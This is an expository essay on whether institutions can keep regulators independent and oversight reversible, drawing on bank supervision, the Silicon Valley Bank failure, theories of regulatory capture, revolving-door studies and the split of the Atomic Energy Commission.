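# Can Institutions Be Designed to Keep Ambition Reversible and Under Oversight? Lessons from Regulatory Failure and Capture

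## What the question asks, and what a historical case can prove

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make and enforce rules for a private activity, such as banking, mining, oil drilling or air travel. Societies want the benefits of these activities but fear the harm, so they let firms proceed on the condition that somebody outside the firm can see what it is doing, stop it and, where possible, undo the result. Courts and legislatures hold governments to a similar condition. These conditions often lapse, as when firms outgrow their regulators' ability to monitor them, ministers abolish inspectorates, or inspectors come to share the views of the firms they inspect. Can anyone design an institution that keeps these conditions in force despite the ambition (the drive to build, grow or gain power) of firms, agencies and politicians?

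### What oversight requires

Bank supervision shows the parts well because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has spent years assessing it country by country. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) noted in *The Making of Good Supervision* that most countries had operated under broadly the same rules but had supervised differently. They wrote that a supervisor needs both the ability and the will to act. Ability means resources, legal authority, sound organization and working relations with other agencies. Will means readiness to intrude on a bank's decisions, question common wisdom and take unpopular steps, and they thought it was harder to build than ability.

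Information is part of ability, but it can fail separately. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 country assessments completed between 2012 and June 2023. Assessors raised concerns about missing or poor data in nearly two thirds of the assessments. About a third of the countries had meaningful weaknesses in their arrangements for making banks correct problems, and assessors found delayed action in a fifth of cases.

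Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows how a supervisor can have much of the information and authority it needs and still not act. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank's rating, but the bank failed first, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The reasons in the review have little to do with anyone's character: decisions needed consensus, policy had put a heavier burden of proof on supervisors, and a favorable rating from when the bank was smaller made a downgrade harder.

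### Madison's proposal, and what there is to design

If will is the scarce ingredient, self-interest is one possible source of it. Madison relied on it in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution. He argued that written limits on each branch of government had proved inadequate, so the government's internal structure had to keep the branches within their limits. Each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay. Officeholders would then need both the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants influence, for example, has a reason to defend the powers of the Senate. Elections remained the primary control, and Madison called the rest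 "auxiliary precautions".

The essay's argument is more flexible than its famous line suggests. Madison accepted that other branches could choose judges, because judges need special qualifications, and he reasoned that permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. One design choice could thus make up for a weakness in another. Madison also expected the legislature to dominate, so he argued for dividing it and strengthening the executive.

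Madison thought the policy of using rival interests as checks ran through private affairs as well as public ones, but it only partly carries over to regulators. Senators defend powers they personally enjoy, whereas an inspector who stops a profitable project usually gains little while the firm may lose a fortune, so someone has to give the inspector a motive. Madison also distrusted "a will independent of the society itself", because such a power might side with the wrong party and nobody could correct it. He had hereditary or self-appointed rulers in mind, but the same concern applies to a regulator made independent of everyone. Elliott and colleagues address much the same worry by pairing independence with accountability.

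To "engineer" an institution is to choose its mission, staffing, funding, tenure, procedures and powers. The IMF's assessors found gaps in most of these. The most common weakness in the institutional setting was insufficient independence, typically because governments influenced appointments and dismissals. The second was a lack of resources. Some supervisors could not revoke a license or penalize an individual. In nearly a fifth of countries, supervisory staff had no legal protection for doing their jobs, or protection with significant gaps. In the United States, a 2015 assessment urged a review of commercial banks' practice of appointing officers to the boards of the Federal Reserve's district banks, which is in tension with Madison's rule about appointments. Supervisors can fix few of these gaps themselves because, as Adrian and colleagues point out, they do not write their own laws or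 mandates. That work falls largely to legislators, who have ambitions of their own.

### Two kinds of reversibility

Reversibility is how easily and quickly people can undo a decision once it proves wrong. It applies to the risky activity itself. A bank can sell a bad investment at a loss, but nobody can undo the release of 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "quasi-option value".

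Oversight is also reversible. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the belief that government agencies are permanent and found that by 1997 the United States had ended 62% of the agencies it had created since 1946. A main cause was political turnover, since an agency's risk rose when its opponents gained power. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets ran no higher risk of abolition, and the replacements did no better. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, stress that ending an agency is itself hard to reverse. Building a substitute takes further resources.

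An agency can also survive while its oversight weakens. In 2019, after Congress passed a law easing bank rules, the Federal Reserve lowered its capital and liquidity requirements for banks such as Silicon Valley Bank. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that higher requirements might not have saved the bank but would likely have made it more resilient. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said more generally, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, that the political battle does not end when a law passes.

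The two kinds of reversibility therefore conflict. A society that wants to keep a risky activity reversible needs oversight that the people under it cannot easily reverse. But oversight can also go wrong, and a body that nobody can change or abolish would be another example of Madison's independent will.

### What counts as capture

The commonest way for oversight to go wrong, if one believes the commentary after any disaster, is capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people use the word far too freely. In their definition, regulatory capture is the consistent or repeated steering of regulation, in law or in application, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. A claim of capture should therefore come with three things:

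- an account of the public interest, stated so that others could show it to be mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet. In their view, the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, and even there they found industry action hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think over-diagnosis is currently the bigger problem.

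Captured regulation can be too strict as well as too lax. In entry-barrier capture, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms weaken or remove the rules that bind them. Carpenter and Moss suspect that corrosive capture has become much more common than the entry-barrier form, now that so many rules concern health, safety and the environment. Cultural capture works by different means. Regulators adopt the industry's view of the world without a bribe or a promise, and may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss demand proof of intent here too, which is hard to provide when the influence works partly below awareness. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, that even James Kwak, who wrote its chapter on cultural capture, recognizes that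 the phenomenon may not meet the editors' standard.

Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture makes a regulation less useful than it could be, and strong capture makes it worse than having none. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, express this with four quantities: the benefits of the regulation B, its costs K, the loss from capture C, and a cut-off η, the net benefit below which the public should prefer something else. Capture is strong when

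B − K − C < η

or, put another way, when C is greater than B − (η + K). Take B = 100, K = 40 and η = 0. Without capture the regulation is worth 60. A loss of C = 30 leaves 30, so capture is weak and the public still gains from the regulation. A loss of C = 70 leaves −10, and capture is strong.

Whether capture counts as strong depends partly on the cut-off, η, which need not be zero. Suppose reformers could replace the agency with a new one worth a net 40. It would then make sense to set η at 40. The critical value of C drops from 60 to 20, and the same loss of 30 now counts as strong capture, although the regulator has not changed. The regulation's original value matters too. With η at zero, a regulation worth only 5 becomes strongly captured at a loss of 6. Strong capture is not necessarily an argument for deregulation. Where firms have made the rules ineffective, Carpenter and Moss think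 wholesale replacement is the more likely remedy.

In practice, these numbers do not appear in a regulator's accounts. B is probably the hardest to measure, because much of it consists of accidents that did not happen.

### Failures without capture

Regulatory failure, the broader term, means that a regulator fails to prevent the harm it exists to prevent, whatever the cause. Incompetence is one cause. Nolan McCarty, in the same book, models industries so complex that even a well-meaning regulator has to rely on firms for information, and policy ends up favoring them. Underfunding is another cause. Steinzor and Shapiro, whose book the Center for Progressive Reform discussed in *Bad Times for Good Government*, write of a "hollowing out" in which an agency's duties stay the same while its resources erode.

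It is hardest to tell whether a regulator has been captured when elected politicians want what the industry wants. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Some of its staff took bribes and lavish gifts from the industry. Yet Carrigan found that the public broadly supported putting energy production first and that legislators had given the agency potentially conflicting goals. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer similarly found that mine safety enforcement changed with the party in power and with public attention after accidents.

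The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Honest inspectors cannot solve the problem if the legislature itself wants more oil. Dividing an industry among several regulators makes collusion harder, but Moss and Carpenter warn that it could worsen McCarty's problem by spreading scarce expertise thinner. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes the intent of the statute as a workable benchmark, so that capture means a departure in the industry's favor from what the legislature enacted. This resolves many cases like Carrigan's, but it is lenient toward an industry that got its way when the legislature wrote the law.

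Wallach's deeper complaint is that an accusation of capture lets the accuser skip showing why a policy is bad. Richard Posner, a judge and another contributor to the book, suggested retiring the term "capture". That seems too drastic when the three-part standard is available, but "regulatory failure" is the accurate label where evidence on industry action is missing. Even then, the cause can remain in dispute. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank attributed the bank's failure partly to looser policy and a less assertive supervisory stance. The law firm Davis Polk reads a second report, by the Fed's inspector general, as more critical of the supervisory staff and much less critical of the policy.

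### What one case can settle

If a regulator really had a safeguard, such as secure funding, and failed anyway, the case refutes the claim that secure funding is enough. It doesn't refute the claim that secure funding helps, which is about how often regulators fail with and without it. A single regulator that resisted its industry for decades refutes the claim that capture is inevitable, and if it did so without secure funding, it also refutes the claim that secure funding is necessary.

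Studying only failures can make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 regulators have a safeguard and 5% of them fail, compared with 20% of the 100 without it. The safeguard cuts the risk of failure to a quarter. But 45 regulators fail with it and 20 without it, so a historian who studied only the failures would find the safeguard in about 70% of them and might well conclude that it didn't help.

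The real record has this bias because commissions of inquiry study only the disasters that happened. Carpenter and Moss say that scholars know much more about how capture makes regulation fail than about the conditions in which regulation succeeds. Hindsight distorts the record further. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that analysis after a crisis all too often finds that policy did too little about extreme events. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a commission found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes. A disaster also does not prove that the regulator failed. Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, whose argument The Regulatory Review summarized in *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), point out that only a ban removes a risk entirely, so some accidents will happen even when regulation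 works perfectly.

Quiet years are no more reliable as evidence, because they can reflect luck as well as good oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's management had a satisfactory rating from 2017 through 2021, and an observer in 2021 could have counted the bank as a success for its supervisors.

Comparing institutions chosen without regard to whether they failed gives better evidence. Adrian and colleagues found that banks tended to be less fragile in countries that better met the international principles on supervisors' powers, independence and resources. Countries that protect their supervisors may have sounder banks for other reasons, so the finding is only suggestive, but it offers evidence on whether safeguards help that no single collapse can. The United States was largely compliant with the principle on supervisors' responsibilities, objectives and powers at its last full assessment, in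 2015, yet in 2023 its supervisors did not use those powers in time.

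## How regulators come to serve the industries they regulate

The most quoted evidence for regulatory capture is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins in December 1892. Olney advised Perkins not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Congress had set up the ICC, the first federal regulatory commission in the United States, five years earlier to stop railroads from charging unreasonable rates and favoring some customers over others. Olney's reasoning, reproduced by Carpenter and Moss, was that the courts had left the commission with almost no real power, yet its existence satisfied the public's demand for supervision. He also expected it to become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. He concluded that the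 railroads would do better to use the commission than to destroy it.

### What the Interstate Commerce Commission did next

The commission's later record only partly supports Olney's forecast. The courts kept the commission weak for most of its first two decades. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given it the power to set rates. Congress granted that power in 1906, and in 1910 it let the commission suspend rate increases while examining them. The commission then became strict, and in 1911 it refused the general increases that the big railroads had requested, although Olney had predicted that it would favor the railroads by that age.

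The change came after the First World War, when Congress instructed the commission in the Transportation Act of 1920 to set rates that would let the railroads as a group earn a fair return. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's licensing powers to interstate trucking, which had become a serious competitor to the railroads. The number of licensed trucking companies then fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely, and by about 1970 the commission was receiving more than 5,000 applications for new licenses each year. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support. Congress lifted most of the controls on both industries in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995.

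So Olney was roughly right about where the commission would end up, but his letter can't show why. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one potentially interested observer made a prediction. Much of the shift also followed from new laws. If the commission is judged by what the legislature intended, it was doing its job when it protected railroad earnings after 1920. To prove capture, a historian would have to show what the railroads did to obtain the laws of 1920 and 1935, or how they got the commission to make decisions that departed from those laws.

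### Do agencies decay with age?

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, developed Olney's remark about age into a general theory of a four-stage life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). During gestation, reformers struggle for years to get a law passed. In its youth, the new commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces better lawyers. Then the public and the politicians who backed it move on to other causes, while the firms remain involved. The mature commission needs support for its budget and powers, and its staff come to value precedent and quiet relations with the firms they deal with every day. In old age, it mostly defends the industry's existing arrangements.

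An agency's age is a poor predictor of capture. The ICC was at its strictest in its third decade. The Civil Aeronautics Board let no new major carrier start up between its creation in 1938 and 1971, so it protected the established airlines from the outset. In the board's fortieth year, its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, was opening the industry to competition.

The evidence supports Bernstein's mechanism better than his timetable. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes the US Congress's overhaul of financial regulation in 2009 and 2010. The debate drew wide press coverage, and a coalition of hundreds of progressive organizations took part. The agencies then had to write the detailed rules. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said that of 475 meetings in the previous five months, over 90% were probably with large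 institutions or corporations. The public's advocates were still involved but had fewer people to send. Meeting counts measure access rather than influence. Still, the imbalance appeared within months, so an agency doesn't need to be old for this to happen.

### Buying regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that its design and operation mainly benefit the industry. He thought that economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads might as well criticize a grocery chain for selling groceries. The state has a power to coerce that firms lack, and firms can use it by seeking subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or official price-fixing.

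Stigler used the American quota on imported oil to show why an industry might prefer protection from competition to a cash subsidy. By his figures, the quota cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, while the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But the quota kept the gains among existing refiners, who would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

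Voters had little reason to fight the oil quotas, which cost them $5 billion, or about $25 per American at the time. A voter who wanted that $25 back would have to learn about the quotas, find a candidate who opposed them, and accept that candidate's position on everything else, but the oil companies could afford full-time representatives. Stigler added that a politician who refused favors to ten large industries would face ten well-funded campaigns to elect someone more obliging. Industries supply votes and money in return for favorable regulation, and most of the people who lose by it never notice.

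Stigler tested the theory on two sets of data. The first covered the limits that every American state put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He related each state's limit to the number of trucks on farms relative to the farm population, the average length of a railroad haul, and the share of highways with a good surface. Farmers wanted heavy trucks. Railroads feared trucks mainly on short hauls, so they had less reason to object where hauls were long. All three variables were statistically significant, and limits were looser where he expected.

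A public-spirited legislature might also have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, give an alternative explanation that they credit to Carpenter. Thinly populated states have long railroad hauls, and they also have fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. One of Stigler's own variables, road quality, represents the public's interest in protecting its highways from damage. The load limits in Texas and Louisiana, which Stigler mentions in passing, are more convincing than his regression because it is hard to think of a safety reason for them. Both states limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

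The other test concerned occupational licenses, which keep unlicensed people out of a trade. Stigler expected an occupation to win licensing earlier in states where it had more members, relative to the labor force, and where more of them lived in big cities and could organize easily. Nine of his estimates were significant and in the predicted direction, but more than half were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration was clearly associated with early licensing (a t-statistic of 4.00, where about 2 is the usual threshold), but the size of the occupation was not (0.59). He admitted that the results were not robust and blamed crude data. For barbers, for example, he used figures from 1930, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that licensing may also have come first where customers most needed protection from bad practitioners.

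Later events weakened the claim that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule". Within about a decade, the United States had removed controls on entry and prices in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, although the theory held that established firms had acquired these controls for their own benefit. Congress had also passed a wave of consumer and environmental laws that industry opposed. Earlier history also fits the theory poorly. Schneiberg and Bartley found that, between 1906 and 1930, American states were more likely to begin regulating fire insurance rates where farmers and small businesses could challenge big business politically, which is nearly the opposite of an industry acquiring its own regulation.

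In 1976 Sam Peltzman adjusted Stigler's theory by modeling a regulator who wants political support from consumers as well as firms, and who therefore never gives the industry everything. Coglianese, writing in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article, accepts most of the criticisms but thinks Stigler was right about the power of business. Congress, for example, has passed very little environmental legislation since the 1970s, and no federal climate law of the kind campaigners have sought for three decades. If business influence explains this, businesses have used it mainly to prevent rules. Stigler's logic of concentrated interests can explain that, but his emphasis on industries seeking regulation cannot.

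### Inferring motives from results

In a note that Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler also wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this rule, anyone who benefits from a regulation probably wanted it and got it. The economist Roger Noll warned that because every regulation redistributes income, a researcher who looks for winners, and for organizations that represent them, is almost certain to find some.

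Carpenter and Moss think much of the evidence for capture has other possible explanations. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that once large firms had paid to comply with workplace limits on cotton dust, they no longer sought to change them. He presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. That may be so, but Carpenter and Moss note that rules also last because of inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public likes them.

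The best-documented case of misdiagnosed capture is the newly created Federal Radio Commission's decision in 1927 not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. A wider band would have made room for more stations. In *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, Moss and Lackow (2008) went back to the record and found that every major interest group had publicly opposed widening the band, and that broadcasters disagreed among themselves at the commission's hearings. The standard account had been that existing stations captured the commission because they feared competition. Other opponents had their own reasons. ProMarket notes, for example, that receiver manufacturers worried because a wider band could have made existing receivers obsolete.

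Moss and Decker (2014) describe in *Capturing History* how such an error sustains itself. A historian uses the theory to infer what the broadcasters must have wanted and done. Other scholars then cite the history as a case that confirms the theory.

Moss and his co-authors undermine the claim that the established stations caused this particular decision, but the agreement in 1927 doesn't prove that the decision was good. People who might have started new stations had no association to speak for them, and listeners may have been thinking only of the sets they already owned. The agreement also doesn't settle the wider argument about early radio. The economist Thomas Hazlett, whose book the Hoover Institution reviewed, rejects the usual story that Congress had to create the commission to end a chaos of interfering signals.

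### What it costs to keep an official honest

Stigler wrote of "the state" as if legislators and officials were the same people. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated them in a 1991 article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, a legislature wants to pay a firm no more than necessary but cannot see the firm's true costs, so it employs a regulator to investigate. If the regulator finds proof that costs are low, it can hand the proof over or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

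Let Δ be what the firm gains if the proof stays hidden. The firm would pay up to Δ for silence, but the official would receive less than the firm spends. Cash bribes are risky, and a favor or a future job is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Let k, a number below 1, be the value to the official of each dollar that the firm spends. The best offer the firm can make is then worth kΔ to the official. To keep the official honest, the legislature needs a reward s for disclosure such that

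s ≥ kΔ

Suppose a utility says its service costs $100 million a year, and the regulator discovers that it really costs $90 million. The firm gains $10 million (Δ) if the regulator hides this. If each dollar the firm offers is worth 30 cents to the regulator (k = 0.3), the firm's best offer is worth $3 million to the regulator. The legislature could pay a $3 million reward for reporting the true cost and still save $7 million.

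In practice, no legislature pays its inspectors $3 million bonuses. Suppose the most it can offer, through promotion and professional standing, is worth $600,000. One remedy is to lower k, which gift bans and waiting periods before officials can join the industry both do. At 0.06 or below, the firm's best offer is worth no more than the honest reward. The other remedy is to lower Δ, the firm's stake, which must fall to $2 million if k stays at 0.3. The legislature can achieve that by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs, so that hiding them brings less profit. But a firm that gets its costs back has less reason to cut them, so the threat of collusion costs the public something even when nobody takes a bribe.

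The model assumes that the firm and the official will both keep an illegal bargain that no court would enforce, so it probably overstates the danger from any single deal. Carpenter and Moss also complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book did not test the theory empirically. Investigators can still use the model to decide where to look, because it implies that officials should be most tempted where they can hide something valuable and the industry can easily reward them.

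### The revolving door

The most convenient reward is a job. Staff often move between agencies and the firms they oversee, a pattern known as the "revolving door". According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, filed 789 notices in five years stating that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed them within days of leaving.

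In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2014) describe two ways the prospect of a private-sector job could affect an official. An SEC lawyer might go easy on companies to please future employers, which they call rent seeking. Under their human capital hypothesis, the lawyer might instead be tougher, because law firms that defend companies against the SEC want to hire people who have shown skill at winning such cases.

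An earlier version of *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered as damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Enforcement was tougher when the lawyer later left for a law firm that defended clients against the SEC. The published version keeps this overall conclusion but also reports some evidence of rent seeking.

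The result doesn't prove that ambition made anybody tougher, since able lawyers may simply win more and also get better job offers. The sample includes only cases that the SEC brought, so it can't show whether officials dropped others to please a future employer. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive.

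Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later work for firms whose applications they handled. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched records from the US Patent and Trademark Office to examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and they were also lenient toward other prospective employers. These patents had broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, a common sign of low quality. The effects were strongest in years when firms were actively hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. This timing is hard to explain if examiners simply went to work for firms with better inventions. It fits Laffont and Tirole's model, since a future job is worth less to an official when nobody is hiring.

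The two agencies may differ partly because their work is not equally visible. A trial lawyer fights in public against opponents who may soon be choosing whom to hire, so toughness improves the lawyer's job prospects. An examiner who grants a doubtful patent has done something routine, and the applicant will not complain. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) surveys the research more widely and similarly finds that whether the revolving door is desirable varies from agency to agency. A uniform ban on such moves would therefore remove a useful incentive at some agencies along with a harmful one at others.

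### Regulators who come to agree with the industry

The revolving door can also influence officials who have no wish to leave. If their colleagues routinely move to the banks, these officials end up dealing with people they used to work with. Kwak counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. These ties matter for cultural capture because of three tendencies he draws from psychology and economics.

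Group identity is one influence. In an experiment, officers in training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Status also matters. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to those labeled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Relationships are a third influence. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the cashiers directly behind them, who could watch them work, but only if they shared enough shifts to care what those colleagues thought.

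Kwak argues that identity, status and relationships all favored the banks before the financial crisis. Bankers were rich and admired, and famous economists supported their theories. No federal agency had consumer protection as its main task until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, so few people became bank regulators in order to protect consumers. When a team setting up the bureau visited a large bank, an executive from another office mistook one of the existing regulator's permanent on-site staff for a member of the team. The regulator's employee answered, "No, I'm one of you." Similarly, oil inspectors at the Minerals Management Service had often grown up in the same towns as the workers they inspected.

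These pressures need not favor industry. Kwak notes that people who choose to work at an environmental agency usually want to protect the environment, which makes them less likely to see the world as polluters do. Recruitment therefore matters, perhaps as much as rules about what officials may do after they leave.

It is much harder to show that cultural influence changed a particular decision. Kwak's leading example concerns the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that allegedly broke California law. During the case, the agency proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business for the state's favorable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to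 the agency, and Citibank won.

The decision clearly helped the bank, but Kwak concedes that a reasonable official could have defended it, since freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. He notes that people always have several reasons for what they believe. The experiments show that identity, status and relationships sway people in general, but the evidence that they sway regulators is mostly anecdotal. Kwak's reply, which seems fair, is that ignoring the possibility would leave agencies protected only against bribery.

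### Depending on the industry for knowledge

A regulator can also come to serve an industry because only the industry understands its own work. In the full version of Nolan McCarty's model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the field, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers.

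In the model, if the agency and the firm want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Those efforts are the agency's only source of knowledge, so a strict agency may end up knowing less than a friendly one.

Bank capital rules illustrate this dependence. A capital requirement sets how much of its own money a bank must hold against its risks. Older international rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everybody knew was wrong. The banks' alternative was to use sophisticated statistical models. Kwak observes that regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between a crude rule and a largely untested theory with eminent supporters. The SEC let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own models. In exchange, it gained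 new oversight powers, which it hardly used.

Firms can deliberately make the dependence worse. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which interest groups flood an agency with complex material, knowing that the law requires it to consider every submission. Without such an effort, the process McCarty describes falls outside the strict definition of capture because the firm does not have to do anything to influence the regulator, but the harm to the public can be the same.

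McCarty (2014) recounts in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that after the financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, opponents wanted the government to leave the structure of the markets alone, and a middle group, which won, wanted to keep the structure but strengthen the regulators. If the model is right, this choice was risky unless the agencies also gained their own expertise, because new powers do not help officials who cannot tell what the banks are doing. Making the banks simpler would have addressed the source of the problem, though it might have meant losing some useful services.

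### Which routes have the best evidence

Career incentives have the strongest direct evidence, because researchers could match individual officials' decisions to their later careers. But that evidence is narrow in scope. It comes from patent examiners and SEC trial lawyers, who handle separate, countable cases. Officials who write capital rules or drilling standards make a few large decisions that are hard to compare.

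Stigler's logic of concentrated interests is good at predicting who will keep taking part, but not who will win. McCarty's argument is persuasive, and the condition it depends on seems common, since the IMF's assessors often found that bank supervisors lacked good data. There are fewer tests of whether complexity itself tilts the outcome. Cultural capture probably happens often, but outsiders can rarely prove it. Bernstein's timetable has the least support.

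The patent study also raises a problem for Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent and action by the industry. An examiner can favor a likely employer without the firm asking for anything, or even knowing. Under their definition, this would not be capture, and an investigator looking for a corrupt bargain would find none. A waiting period before officials can join firms they have dealt with would still help, because it makes the job less valuable to the official whether or not anyone has offered it.

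## Separating promotion from policing

Politicians create a mission conflict when they tell one agency both to promote an activity, or earn money from it, and to police it. The agency can then favor its industry even when no firm offers its staff anything. The standard remedy is to split the agency. The US Congress split its nuclear agency in 1974, the US Interior Department split its offshore drilling agency in 2010 and 2011, and Japan took responsibility for nuclear safety away from its industry ministry in 2012.

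### How one goal crowds out the other

Suppose an agency both leases the seabed to oil companies and inspects their rigs. Everyone can see how many acres it leased and how much money it collected each year, but nobody can see the accidents its inspectors prevented. A director who neglects leasing will hear complaints within months, while one who neglects inspection will probably hear none for years.

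To see how strong this pressure can be, suppose the director moves inspectors to permit work, which brings in an extra $50 million a year but raises the annual chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 2%. The added risk costs the public an average of $200 million a year, four times the gain. Yet the chance of a five-year term without an accident falls only from about 95% to about 90%. About nine in ten directors who made this choice would leave office with higher revenue and no accident, and their successors might well conclude that the agency had never needed those inspectors.

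The same preference for countable results can distort safety work. *Lessons Learned*, part of the official inquiry report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recounts that BP reported its injury rates and spills fell by about 75% after 1999. But in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, rather than process safety, which concerns the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. Explosions, unlike minor injuries, are too rare to use for scoring managers each year. An agency whose only duty is safety could make the same mistake.

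Splitting the agency puts safety under a leader who isn't responsible for revenue. The conflict remains, because the minister, president or legislature above both agencies still wants production as well as safety. Trade-offs between the two move up to that level, where they may be easier to see. A split can also bias safety officials toward refusing too much, because the public blames their agency for accidents but rarely credits it for the oil or electricity it allowed.

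### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and its head, Milton Shaw, prioritized the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it consumes. In the early 1970s small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts questioned the standards the agency was defending.

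Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975. Weapons and reactor development went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, along with some of their habits. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC did not make sure that operators at other plants learned from the incident. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices, nearly five years after Congress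 had removed the duty to promote.

Davis-Besse shows that regulators can worry about a nuclear plant owner's costs even when they have no duty to promote the industry. In 2001 the NRC let the plant run about six weeks longer than its staff had wanted before shutting down for an inspection. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare the owner money.

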